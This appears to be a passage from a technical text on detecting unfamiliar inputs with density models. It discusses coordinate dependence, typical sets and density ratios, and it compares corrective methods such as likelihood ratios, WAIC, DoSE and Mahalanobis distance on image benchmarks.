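The models in the last section, which failed to rate house numbers as unlikely, only approximated the density of their training data. Several researchers have argued that even a perfect model could fail. They point out that an input's density depends on the units used to describe it, that an input can have a high density and still almost never occur, and that Bayes' rule requires a second distribution, which a model of familiar data does not contain. Others reply that the known failures are errors of estimation.

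### Density depends on the coordinates

Suppose that the waiting time x between two events follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that p(x) = e^(−x). The density is 0.99 at x = 0.01 and 0.37 at x = 1, so a detector that flags low densities treats the shorter wait as more familiar. Now record the same waits on a logarithmic scale, y = log x. Density is probability per unit of length, and the logarithm stretches the region near zero, so that the interval from 0.01 to 0.02 becomes as long as the interval from 1 to 2. The density on the new scale is

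p(y) = x e^(−x)

which is 0.0099 at x = 0.01 and 0.37 at x = 1. The shorter wait is now about 37 times less dense than the longer one, although the events are the same and both densities are exactly correct.

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, built a general argument on this fact. They start from a principle: with unlimited data and a model that can represent anything, a detector's verdict should not change when someone re-describes the inputs in a continuous and reversible way. A perfect classifier meets this standard, because it can undo the re-description and then give the same label. A density does not. If f is the re-description, the new density at f(x) is

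p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

where the denominator is the factor by which f stretches the space around x. The volume term in a normalizing flow comes from the same formula.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that the right choice of f can produce almost any ranking. Take any continuous score s(x) that always stays above some positive number. To make the new density equal s(x) at every point, it is enough to replace the last coordinate, x_D, with

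z_D = ∫₀^(x_D) p(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t) / s(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t) dt

The new coordinate advances at the rate p/s. Dividing p by this stretch factor leaves s as the new density. Someone could therefore choose an s that is low for every familiar input and high for every anomaly. Setting s = 1 gives every input a density of 1. For the waiting times, the new coordinate is then z = 1 − e^(−x).

They also show that holding the overall distribution fixed does not help. In two or more dimensions, the data can be re-described so that any two chosen points swap densities while the overall distribution stays the same. A flow that turns its training data into a perfect standard Gaussian could therefore still place an anomaly where a familiar input should be.

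These functions are contrived, and many everyday changes of units are harmless. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) notes that a linear change, such as metres to feet, divides every density by the same number and so preserves the ranking, while a non-linear change can reverse it. Image encodings are usually non-linear; image files, for example, store roughly the square root of light intensity. If one picture has half the light intensity of another at each of its 3,072 values, switching from intensity to its square root lowers the darker picture's log density relative to the other's by half a bit per value, or about 1,500 bits in total. The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN was about 3,300 bits, so a routine choice of encoding can matter a great deal.

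But coordinates can't fully explain that gap. PixelCNN failed on the same datasets, even though it assigns probabilities to a finite set of pixel values, and relabelling those values doesn't change their probabilities.

For discrete data, the equivalent choice is how finely to divide the possibilities. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes hypothetical training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, and so are the breeds within each species, each dog breed has a probability of 1/2,000 and each cat breed 1/20. A perfect model of breeds would therefore give every dog a probability 100 times lower than every cat, which doesn't help detect other animals. A model of species alone would give dogs and cats the same probability.

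Le Lan and Dinh have a similar example with a picture made of coloured pixels. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The black pixels spread over a region of colour space 1,000 times larger than the white region, so black and white have the same density, about 0.001, while the grey has a density of 0.0001. A density detector flags the grey pixels and passes the white ones, whereas a person would pick out the white dots. The detector is right that the grey pixels are ten times rarer than the white ones, but it lacks the information that people see dark grey and black as nearly the same colour.

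### High density without high probability

The log density of the standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions falls by half the squared distance from the origin. The density is highest at the origin, but samples almost never come near it. The squared distance is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so a sample's distance from the origin is about √3,072, or 55.4. The standard deviation of that distance is only about 0.7, so nearly all samples are between 53 and 58 from the origin. Their log density is about 1,536 nats lower than at the origin. A detector that flags low density would rank the origin as the least novel possible input.

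This is because the volume at distance r from the origin grows as r^3,071, while the density falls as e^(−r²/2). Their product peaks close to r = 55.4 and is negligible near r = 0.

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, used a 784-dimensional version of this example to argue that exact likelihoods might still be a poor test for unfamiliar inputs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed it as the explanation for the failures on images. Their argument uses the *typical set*, the region that holds nearly all the probability. If H is the entropy of a distribution, the typical set for sequences of N inputs contains every sequence with

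| −(1/N) Σ log p(x_n) − H | ≤ ε

for some small ε. In words, the average Shannon surprise of the sequence must be close to its expected value. When N is large enough, a random sequence satisfies this with a probability above 1 − ε. A single input with many dimensions can play the part of a long sequence, and for the standard normal the typical set is then a thin shell of radius √d, where d is the number of dimensions.

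Nalisnick and colleagues pointed to similar behaviour in trained models. An all-black image had the highest density of any input they had tried on their FashionMNIST model, but the model never generated one. Their CIFAR-10 model never generated anything like a house number either. They proposed flagging inputs whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low.

This argument is related to the one about coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh describe a three-dimensional Gaussian using distance from the origin and angles. In these coordinates, the density is zero at the origin and peaks some distance away, because the stretch factor now includes the growth in volume. Whether the origin is the densest point therefore depends on the choice of coordinates.

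Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice of which inputs to count as normal. They consider a list of ones and zeros in which each entry has a 75% chance of being a one. With 100 entries, the list of all ones has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹³, and any particular list with 75 ones has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁵. The typical set consists of lists with close to 75 ones, so it leaves out the most probable list. Replacing one of its lists with the all-ones list would give a set of the same size and slightly higher probability, so small size and high probability can't be the reason for preferring the typical set. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the typical set is not the smallest set of high probability. It is special because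 its members have nearly equal probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues see no reason why a detector should need that.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* points out that the result also depends on which feature of the input one checks. Instead of the distance from the origin, one could check the average of the 3,072 coordinates, which lies within about 0.05 of zero for nearly all samples. The origin passes this check because its average is exactly zero. The point with every coordinate equal to 1 fails it, because its average is 55 standard deviations from zero, even though the point lies at exactly the typical distance from the origin.

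These objections count against the typical set as a definition of "familiar", but it still makes sense to flag the all-ones list. If a sensor produced that list, an engineer would suspect that it was stuck. The engineer would have no similar reason to suspect a fault if the sensor produced one particular jumble of 75 ones and 25 zeros. Flagging either list would cause practically no false alarms, so the case for flagging the all-ones list depends on what faulty sensors tend to do, which p(x) doesn't include.

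### What Bayes' rule requires

Let q(x) be the density of unfamiliar inputs and π the share of inputs in deployment that are unfamiliar. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is unfamiliar are

[π / (1 − π)] × [q(x) / p(x)]

The first factor is the same for every input, so the *density ratio* q(x)/p(x) determines the ranking. A perfect model of familiar data gives only the denominator, p(x). The ratio also doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because changing coordinates divides both densities by the same stretch factor.

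*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* illustrates this with familiar inputs from N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar inputs from N(2, 1). The ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar density is e^(2x−2), which rises with x, so the best detector ranks inputs by x. A detector that flags low familiar density ranks them by |x| instead. The familiar density is 0.054 at x = −2 and 0.130 at x = 1.5, so this detector ranks −2 as more suspicious. But at −2 the familiar density is about 400 times the unfamiliar density, while at 1.5 the unfamiliar density is 2.7 times the familiar density.

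Ranking inputs by low density instead of by the ratio lowers the AUROC from 0.921 to 0.855. Let X be a random familiar input and Y a random unfamiliar one. The ratio ranks them correctly when Y − X is positive, which has probability 0.921. Low density ranks them correctly when |Y| > |X|, which happens when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. These two quantities are independent, and each is positive with probability 0.921, so the AUROC is 0.921² + 0.079² = 0.855. Even a perfect density model therefore falls short of the best possible detector here, though it is still fairly good.

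Ranking by low density would be optimal if half of the unfamiliar inputs came from N(2, 1) and half from N(−2, 1), because the ratio would then rise with |x|. The better detector in the original example did better because it was designed using the direction from which unfamiliar inputs would come.

The same example shows how a worse density model can be a better detector. Suppose a developer models the familiar data as N(μ, 1). The best fit is μ = 0, but lowering μ raises the AUROC towards its maximum of 0.921, and at μ = −2 the AUROC is already close to that. The error helps only because it moves μ away from the unfamiliar inputs. If they came from N(−2, 1) instead, the model with μ = −2 would have an AUROC of 0.145.

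### Better fits and worse detection

Larger models show a similar conflict. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a mixture of Gaussians, one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, fitted to the features that a ResNet-50 image classifier computes for ImageNet. Gradually replacing the mixture's estimated covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary together, made the fit to familiar images steadily worse. It also made the model steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD, a set of images of things outside those classes.

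Among the RealNVP flows in the last section, those that fit faces worst were also poor at detecting CIFAR-10 images. Detection improved with fit up to a point, then declined.

The Diffusion Transformer detected some kinds of unfamiliar images better than others. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and its average error is related to a bound on the likelihood, so the researchers used the error as a novelty score. With a model trained on ImageNet, the score worked reasonably well on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, but failed badly on a collection of textures. After the researchers added noise to texture images, the model often reconstructed them accurately, although it had never trained on them.

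None of these models is perfect, so the results can't show directly what a perfect one would do. The diffusion score, for example, only approximates a bound on the likelihood. But the results do show that a developer can't find the best detector by picking the model with the best fit.

Zhang and colleagues ran the comparison with an exact density. They treated a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution, so the images it generated counted as familiar data and their density was known. They then trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of these images for only 50 epochs. The smaller model fit the images clearly worse than the true density did (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45), but it was better at telling them from CelebA faces (AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96). The exact density therefore did worse at detection than a poor estimate, though the margin is small and comes from one pair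 of datasets.

They explain that this can happen only if the *supports* of the two distributions overlap. A distribution's support is the set of inputs where its density is positive. Glow gives every image a positive density, so faces lie within the support of the generated data. When supports overlap, no detector can be perfect, and some wrong model can beat the right one. For example, a model proportional to p(x)/q(x) ranks inputs exactly as the density ratio does.

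Zhang and colleagues treat these consequences as reasons to doubt that the real CIFAR-10 and SVHN distributions overlap. This is not very convincing, because the two-Gaussian example has both consequences and is not implausible. An overlap could also be so slight that the unavoidable errors would never appear in practice.

### The case for estimation error

Zhang and colleagues agree that a perfect density model can fail in principle. They prove that for almost any score computed from a single input, even with full knowledge of p(x), some other data distribution produces exactly the same distribution of scores, so the detector's AUROC against it is 0.5. In one of their examples, familiar points come from a two-dimensional standard normal, and each unfamiliar point is a familiar one moved onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the origin. The density depends only on that distance,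 so neither a density score nor a typicality score can detect the change. Plotting a few dozen points together would reveal the line, but a system that has to judge one input at a time can't use that pattern.

Their disagreement is about what went wrong on images. They find it reasonable to assume that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have disjoint supports, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution however many samples they took. If so, the true density of a house number under that distribution is zero. The arguments against a perfect model then no longer apply to this pair, because a change of coordinates can't raise a density of zero and a house number can't be a high-density input that rarely occurs. Low density separates the two datasets perfectly, and so does the density ratio, which is infinite wherever p(x) is zero and q(x) is not.

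Under this assumption the trained models must be wrong about house numbers, but their error could be tiny. Zhang and colleagues imagine a million equally likely familiar images and 10,000 unfamiliar ones that should have zero probability. If a model moved 1% of the probability from the familiar images to the unfamiliar ones and spread it evenly, each familiar image would have a probability of 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ and each unfamiliar one 10⁻⁶. The average log-likelihood of familiar images would fall by only 0.01 nats, from −13.8155 to −13.8255, but the AUROC would drop from 1 to 0. With 100 unfamiliar images, a loss of 0.0001 nats would be enough for the same drop. Such a model would also hardly ever generate an unfamiliar image, which explains the observation that first suggested typicality.

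Real datasets may well have this imbalance, because far more combinations of pixel values make a textured picture than a smooth one. Zhang and colleagues don't establish this, and they say the assumption of disjoint supports is untestable. They do show that existing networks can represent a better solution. They trained PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, to raise the likelihood of FashionMNIST and lower that of MNIST. The AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of FashionMNIST images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. But this training required examples from MNIST, and the earlier flow trained to give faces a low likelihood did not learn to give house numbers one too.

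A measurement by Choi and colleagues also supports estimation error as the explanation. A perfect Glow would map CIFAR-10 images to points about 55.4 from the origin. The models they trained put CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA images at average distances between 42 and 54, so even the familiar images were not where a perfect model would have put them.

Some typicality tests succeed at detecting outliers, but researchers disagree about why. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) takes the success of its own test as a sign that a model can be well calibrated even when plain likelihood fails to detect outliers. Zhang and colleagues reply that these tests may be correcting the model's errors. If a model mistakenly gives images of house numbers a very high likelihood, a test that flags very high likelihoods will flag them whether or not the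 typical set is relevant.

Le Lan and Dinh answer that disjoint supports are fragile, since adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere. This is true, but the density of a house-number image could still be extremely low. If each of its 3,072 values differed by 0.1 from the closest CIFAR-10 image, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, its log density would be roughly 150,000 nats lower than that image's. By comparison, the square-root encoding shifted log densities by about 1,000 nats. For datasets this far apart, only a contrived change of coordinates would reverse the ranking, so Le Lan and Dinh's argument is stronger when familiar and unfamiliar inputs are close together.

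Disjoint supports are also a less natural assumption for a deployed system than for two benchmark datasets. If one kitchen in 10,000 has a vase on the worktop, the vase lies within the support of the distribution of kitchens, but a coffee robot trained in 1,000 of those kitchens will probably never have seen one. A perfect model of kitchens would give the vase a low but positive density. The exact value would again depend on the coordinates and would give no information about what other unfamiliar objects are like.

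### Low density compared with what?

The best defence of density-based detection is that a density always involves a comparison, and its meaning is clear once that comparison is stated. A density is the probability in a small region divided by the region's size, and the rule for measuring size is called the *reference measure*. For the waiting times, plain units measure an interval by its length in seconds, and log units measure it by the ratio of its endpoints. The two densities differ because they divide the same probability by different measures of size.

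The same issue arises in hypothesis testing, where conclusions drawn from a density alone could change with an arbitrary choice of coordinates, such as a map projection. *The e-value and the Full Bayesian Significance Test* (2022) defines the surprise function used in one test as a density divided by an explicit reference density, so the result does not depend on the coordinates.

Le Lan and Dinh note that Bishop's original method can be read as a density ratio with a uniform background distribution. Flagging low p(x) then amounts to assuming that unfamiliar inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere in the chosen coordinates. In the exponential example, choosing the log scale is equivalent to choosing a background that is uniform in log x. That background has a density proportional to 1/x on the original scale, and dividing e^(−x) by 1/x gives x e^(−x), the density on the log scale.

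For images, a uniform background distribution over pixel values produces random noise. With 256 brightness levels, it assigns every image 8 bits per dimension. The CIFAR-10 Glow in the last section scored random noise at nearly twice that, and both photographs and house numbers at less than half of it. Compared with noise, house numbers look like familiar data, so a low-likelihood detector was catching noise, the kind of unfamiliar input it implicitly assumed.

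Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on what the system measures. If the coffee robot records only where objects stand on the worktop, a uniform background is a sensible guess, because a strange object could appear in one place about as easily as another. A low density then means that familiar objects rarely stand there. The robot's camera images have no such natural background, since a uniform one would consist of random pixel values, which look nothing like a picture of a vase. A developer who knows more can supply a better background. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* adds that well-chosen coordinates may still help in practice, even though a density ratio does not formally depend on them.

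## Can density-based detection be repaired?

Bayes' rule ranks inputs by the ratio q(x)/p(x), but a model of familiar data gives only p(x). Since 2018, researchers have proposed many corrections, most of them tested on the case where models assign a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to photographs. Several use a substitute for q(x) in the ratio. Others look for different signs of novelty in the fitted model, or replace the pixels with learned features. None trains on examples of the novel inputs, so each must assume something about how those inputs will differ from familiar ones.

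### Background models and file compression

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argued that background pixels confound the likelihood of an image. They trained one autoregressive model on the familiar images and a second, heavily regularized *background model* on copies with randomly altered pixels. The score is

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

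and a low value marks the input as novel. If object and background are independent, each log-likelihood is the sum of an object part and a background part. Both models should predict the background about equally well, so the subtraction removes it.

Suppose a picture of a familiar mug on a wooden worktop has a log-likelihood of −1,000 nats, with −900 from the wood grain and −100 from the mug. A picture of a vase on plain steel might score −500, with −300 from the steel and −200 from the vase, so the vase looks more familiar by likelihood alone. If the background model predicts both surfaces as well as the full model does but gives each object −250, the log-likelihood ratio is 150 for the mug and 50 for the vase, which correctly ranks the mug as more familiar. The method assumes that novelty lies in the object, so it could easily miss a familiar mug in an unfamiliar kitchen. It also assumes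 that altering pixels disrupts the objects but not the statistics of the background.

Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested the likelihood ratio with Glow, using a mutation rate of 0.15 for the background model's training images. For a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.064, the same as for plain likelihood. The two methods' AUROCs also agreed to within 0.001 against CIFAR-100, CelebA and ImageNet, so the background term seems to have barely changed the ranking. This is weak evidence against the original method, because that method used autoregressive models. Morningstar and colleagues suggest that the ratio might do better with a different kind of model.

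Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, used file compression instead of a second network. They had observed that simple images tend to get high likelihoods. Their score is

S(x) = −(1/D) log₂ p(x) − c(x)

where D is the number of values in the image and c(x) is the size of the compressed file in bits per dimension. A high score marks the input as novel. For instance, if a photograph has 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and compresses to 6, it scores −2.5. A house number with 2.4 bits under the model that compresses to 4 scores −1.6, so it now ranks as more novel than the photograph.

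This is also a likelihood ratio. A compressor that stores x in k bits corresponds to a distribution that gives x a probability of about 2^(−k), and this distribution replaces the background model. The correction therefore assumes that the density model has less of an advantage over a general-purpose compressor on novel images than on familiar ones.

Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, re-tested the correction with PNG compression and a *continuous normalizing flow*, which transforms an image into its z values gradually by following a differential equation. The correction raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.105 to 0.782. But for a model trained on CelebA, it lowered the AUROC from 0.728 to 0.224 against CIFAR-10 and from 0.179 to 0.077 against SVHN. Serrà and colleagues had not reported results for models trained on faces. PNG size is evidently not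 a suitable background for every training set, and many kinds of data have no standard compressor.

### The typicality test

Nalisnick and colleagues turned the idea of the typical set into a test for batches of M inputs:

1. Average −log p(x) over the training images to estimate the entropy, Ĥ.
2. Draw 50 random batches of M images from held-out familiar data. For each batch, measure how far its average −log p(x) is from Ĥ.
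3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these distances.
4. In deployment, flag a batch if | −(1/M) Σ log p(x_m) − Ĥ | exceeds the threshold.

With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches when each batch had 2 images and all of them when each had 10, with false alarms at about 1%. Larger batches help because the gap between the two datasets' average likelihoods stays the same, while the spread of a batch average shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the batch size.

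Needing batches is a serious limitation for a deployed system, because the test assumes that each batch is entirely novel or entirely familiar. The coffee robot has to judge one scene. It could average 25 camera frames of the vase, but nearly identical frames have nearly identical likelihoods, so averaging would hardly reduce the spread. For single images, Morningstar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.870 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and Bomatter and colleagues measured 0.790. Both scores are much higher than plain likelihood achieves, but too low to rely on when novel inputs are rare.

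The test also fails when novel inputs have an average likelihood close to that of the training data. For a Glow trained on CelebA, the average for CIFAR images was closer to Ĥ than the average for held-out faces, so no batch size would have helped. When Nalisnick and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model against CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of different subjects, the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images.

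One of their side experiments bears on the dispute over whether typicality or estimation error explains the failures. They estimated Ĥ from images the model had generated instead of from training images. The two estimates would agree if the model were perfect. But for a Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on batches of 25 pictures of letters, the test flagged every batch when it used the estimate from training images and none when it used the estimate from generated images. This fits Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that typicality tests work by correcting the model's errors.

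### Disagreement within an ensemble

Choi and colleagues trained five Glow models from different random starting points and scored each input by

WAIC(x) = mean of log p(x) − variance of log p(x)

with the mean and variance taken across the five models. The name stands for Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, and a low value marks the input as novel. Averaging alone does little, as the earlier experiment with five Glows found, so the variance has to do the work. The assumption is that separately trained models agree about familiar inputs, which the training data pins down, and disagree about novel ones.

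Choi and colleagues reported that WAIC raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.075 for a single model to 1.00. The result puzzled them because their own analysis indicated that WAIC should not work. In a toy experiment with ensembles of Gaussians, the WAIC score was highest at the centre, as the density was, so it could not correct for typicality.

Other groups have not reproduced the gain. Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glows and found that the WAIC scores of house numbers overlapped with or exceeded those of photographs. Using Choi and colleagues' optimizer and early stopping made no difference. Morningstar and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.143 with Glow, and Bomatter and colleagues got 0.332 with continuous flows. In the 2026 experiment, the five models disagreed about as much on photographs as on house numbers. Bomatter and colleagues suggest that their flows give more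 stable likelihoods than Glow, but that can't explain the failures with Glow.

The weight the formula gives to the disagreement also depends on the units, because it subtracts a squared quantity from an unsquared one. Expressing the likelihood per dimension rather than per image divides the mean by 3,072 but the variance by 3,072², which makes the variance almost irrelevant. On credit-card transactions, Choi and colleagues' ensemble had an AUROC of 0.947, barely above the 0.946 of a single model. Given three failed replications, the result of 1.00 is not a good reason to choose this method.

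### Checking several statistics at once

Two very different inputs can have the same likelihood. In a flow, log p(x) is the sum of the Gaussian term and the volume term. If familiar images typically have a Gaussian term of −60 and a volume term of −40, an image with −40 and −60 has the same total of −100. It would pass both a likelihood threshold and a typicality test, although each term is far from its usual value.

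*Density of states estimation* (DoSE) checks the parts as well as the total. Morningstar and colleagues took the name from statistical physics, where the density of states describes how many configurations of a system share a given value of some quantity, such as energy. The procedure for a flow is as follows:

1. Train the flow on familiar images.
2. Compute three statistics T_j for each training image: the log-likelihood, the Gaussian term and the volume term.
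3. Fit a smoothed histogram k_j to the training values of each statistic.
4. Score a new image by Σ log k_j(T_j(x)), and flag it if the sum is below a threshold set on held-out familiar images.

DoSE had an AUROC of 0.973 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. On CelebA against CIFAR-10, where the likelihoods overlap, it reached 0.861, compared with 0.634 for the typicality test on the same models. Adding the three terms treats the statistics as independent, but they aren't, because one is the sum of the other two. Morningstar and colleagues also tried a one-class support vector machine, which draws a single boundary around the training values of all three statistics. It did better on CelebA against CIFAR-10 (0.949) and slightly worse on CIFAR-10 against SVHN (0.955).

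DoSE assumes that novel inputs are unusual in at least one of the chosen statistics, but statistics taken from a flow trained on pixels have little to do with an image's content. Against CIFAR-100, the better version of DoSE reached an AUROC of only 0.571. No method in the comparison could reliably tell CIFAR-10 photographs from upside-down copies of them, and the best AUROC on that task was 0.533.

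Bomatter and colleagues look for novelty in the z values themselves. Their method, Signal in the Noise, uses the fact that a sample from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions consists of 3,072 independent draws from N(0, 1). If a flow maps familiar images to that Gaussian, the z values of a single familiar image should look like a large random sample from N(0, 1), and a statistical test can check whether they do.

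The method uses two tests. The *Anderson–Darling statistic* sorts the values and measures how far their distribution departs from the bell curve, so it responds to a wrong average, spread or shape. The other test looks for patterns in the order of the values. It computes their power spectrum, which shows how strongly each frequency is present, and divides the spectrum's standard deviation by its mean. For independent Gaussian values the result should be about 1, and repeating patterns push it higher. The score is

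S(x) = max( F_AD(x), F_CV(x) )

where each F is the share of held-out familiar images with a lower value on that test. An image therefore counts as novel if either result is unusual.

Sorting 3,072 random draws from N(0, 1) from smallest to largest doesn't change their distance from the origin, so their Gaussian density stays the same, as does the Anderson–Darling statistic. But the sorted list has an obvious trend, which appears in the spectrum as a strong low frequency. Kirichenko and colleagues had noticed that the outlines of images survive in a flow's z values, and the spectral test uses that defect as a signal.

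The table shows AUROCs from the two re-tests. Morningstar and colleagues used Glow, and Bomatter and colleagues used a continuous flow. The first dataset in each pair is the familiar one.

| Score | CIFAR-10 / SVHN, Glow | CIFAR-10 / SVHN, continuous flow | CelebA / CIFAR-10, Glow | CelebA / CIFAR-10, continuous flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 0.064 | 0.105 | 0.404 | 0.728 |
| Background ratio | 0.064 | – | 0.323 | – |
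| Complexity correction | – | 0.782 | – | 0.224 |
| Typicality, single image | 0.870 | 0.790 | 0.634 | 0.688 |
| WAIC | 0.143 | 0.332 | 0.507 | 0.609 |
| DoSE (histograms) | 0.973 | 0.802 | 0.861 | 0.717 |
| Signal in the Noise | – | 0.946 | – | 0.910 |

In both re-tests, the testing team's own method performed best, so an independent comparison might be less favorable. Results also vary a lot between setups. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, DoSE scored 0.976 in its inventors' own test and 0.432 in the 2026 test, where Signal in the Noise scored only 0.671. Image resizing can affect scores on this pair. Bomatter and colleagues cite an earlier detector whose AUROC was 0.999 when its developers enlarged the smaller images, which blurs them, and 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones.

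Signal in the Noise was also the best on average at detecting 19 kinds of image corruption, with a mean AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78 for DoSE. It fails mainly on pictures with large flat backgrounds. The flow doesn't turn flat areas into proper noise, even in CIFAR-10 images, so the Anderson–Darling statistic raises false alarms on such pictures.

The theory also has a gap. Bomatter and colleagues argue that z follows the Gaussian if and only if x follows the familiar distribution. This is true of distributions, but it doesn't determine whether a single anomalous image will have an unusual z. Le Lan and Dinh showed that a perfect flow can map an anomaly to a completely ordinary z. Tests on images suggest that real flows often leave visible traces of anomalies in z, but this is an empirical finding about these networks and could change with the architecture.

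The paper promises strict control of false alarms, but the guarantee is fairly loose at realistic sample sizes. With n familiar images for calibration and a target rate α, the false positive rate is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

α + 4√(ln(4/δ)/n) + √(ln(2/δ)/n)

For 5,000 images, a target of 5% and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 20%. The measured rates were much closer to the target. A threshold can be set on familiar data for any score, so this control is not a special advantage of the method.

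### From pixels to features

All of the methods so far start from a density over pixels. The alternative is to compute p over the internal features of a network that has already learned to recognise things. The most common version is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which Lee and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2018. It works as follows:

1. Run the training images through a classifier and record the features e(x) from the layer just before the output.
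2. Compute the mean μ_c of the features for each class c.
3. Compute a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together around their class means.
4. Score a new input by its squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured relative to that variation:

d²(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Suppose a model has two features, with mean (0, 0) for mugs and (10, 0) for spoons. Within each class, both features have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a point at offset (a, b) from a class mean is (a² + b² − 1.6ab)/0.36.

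A new input at (2, 2) has a squared distance of 4.4 to mugs and 260 to spoons, so its score is 4.4, the smaller of the two. An input at (2, −2) has squared distances of 40 to mugs and 118 to spoons, so its score is 40. Both inputs are the same straight-line distance from the mug mean, but the second scores higher because it combines a high value of one feature with a low value of the other, which is rare among mugs.

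This is still density estimation, because if the features of each class follow a Gaussian with covariance Σ, then −log p is half the squared distance plus a constant. The density of mugs at (2, −2) is about 50 million times lower than at (2, 2). The difference from Bishop's design is the coordinates, which the classifier learned by training to separate the classes.

A Gaussian may be too crude for real features. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) fitted a diffusion model to them instead. They passed ImageNet images through a pretrained *encoder*, a network that turns an image into a list of features, and trained a small diffusion model on the lists. Training took about 12 minutes on one graphics processor. Because a diffusion model can be rewritten as a continuous flow, they could use it to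 compute likelihoods and flag inputs with low ones. In an initial comparison, a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels still gave house numbers a higher likelihood than photographs, but one trained on features from a CIFAR-10 classifier did not.

With features from a vision transformer (ViT), the diffusion model's average AUROC over four sets of unfamiliar images was 0.952. Mahalanobis distance, a Gaussian method from 2018 that uses class labels, scored 0.960. When Ding and colleagues gave the diffusion model labels too, it scored 0.964, only slightly better than the simpler method. On features from three convolutional networks, it did worse than Mahalanobis distance. With a ResNet-50, for example, it scored 0.841 with labels, against 0.883 for Mahalanobis distance.

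The choice of encoder mattered more than the choice of detector. Without labels, the average AUROC was 0.932 with DINOv2, an encoder trained on 142 million images, and 0.638 with MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches of images. On photographs of plants and animals, the AUROC with MAE was 0.414, worse than guessing. In a medical test that treated tissue images without tumours as familiar and those with tumours as novel, the AUROC was 0.894 with an encoder trained on tissue images and 0.613 with one trained on everyday photographs.

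The ViT behind these results had trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection than the ImageNet classes that served as familiar data. Its training data probably included some of the classes treated as novel, which may be why its features separated them so well. Developers of a deployed system can't rely on such overlap for objects that nobody has photographed before.

Ding and colleagues also varied the diffusion model's training settings and found that detection improved as the fit to DINOv2 features improved. The last section's result for ResNet-50 features was the opposite, as the identity matrix fitted worse but detected better. In the mug example, the identity matrix would give both inputs a score of 8. Whether a better fit helps seems to depend on whether novel features stand out in the directions where familiar features vary least.

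### Where the remaining errors come from

When a feature-based detector misses a novel input, either the features don't contain the difference or the detector fails to use it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* separates these causes with an oracle, a linear classifier trained to tell familiar features from unfamiliar ones using labelled examples of both, which no real detector has. The researchers trained an oracle for each combination of four ImageNet classifiers (two ResNets and two ViTs) and three sets of unfamiliar images, then tested it on held-out images.

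The researchers then gave the Mahalanobis distance a smaller advantage by running principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, on familiar and unfamiliar features together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC. Comparing the resulting score with those of the ordinary distance and the oracle splits the ordinary detector's error, 1 − AUROC, into parts. If the ordinary distance scored 0.75, the version with selected directions 0.87 and the oracle 0.90, the researchers would attribute 0.12 of the error to *irrelevant features*, which the detector should have ignored, and 0.10 to *indistinguishable features*, leaving 0.03 for other causes.

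Both kinds of error were substantial. Selecting directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, and for the ViTs it nearly closed the gap to the oracle. On ImageNet-OOD, the hardest of the three sets, even the oracle made clear errors. A small experiment shows how this can happen. A network trained to recognise only aeroplanes, cats and trucks can do so without features that separate cats from dogs, and its Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

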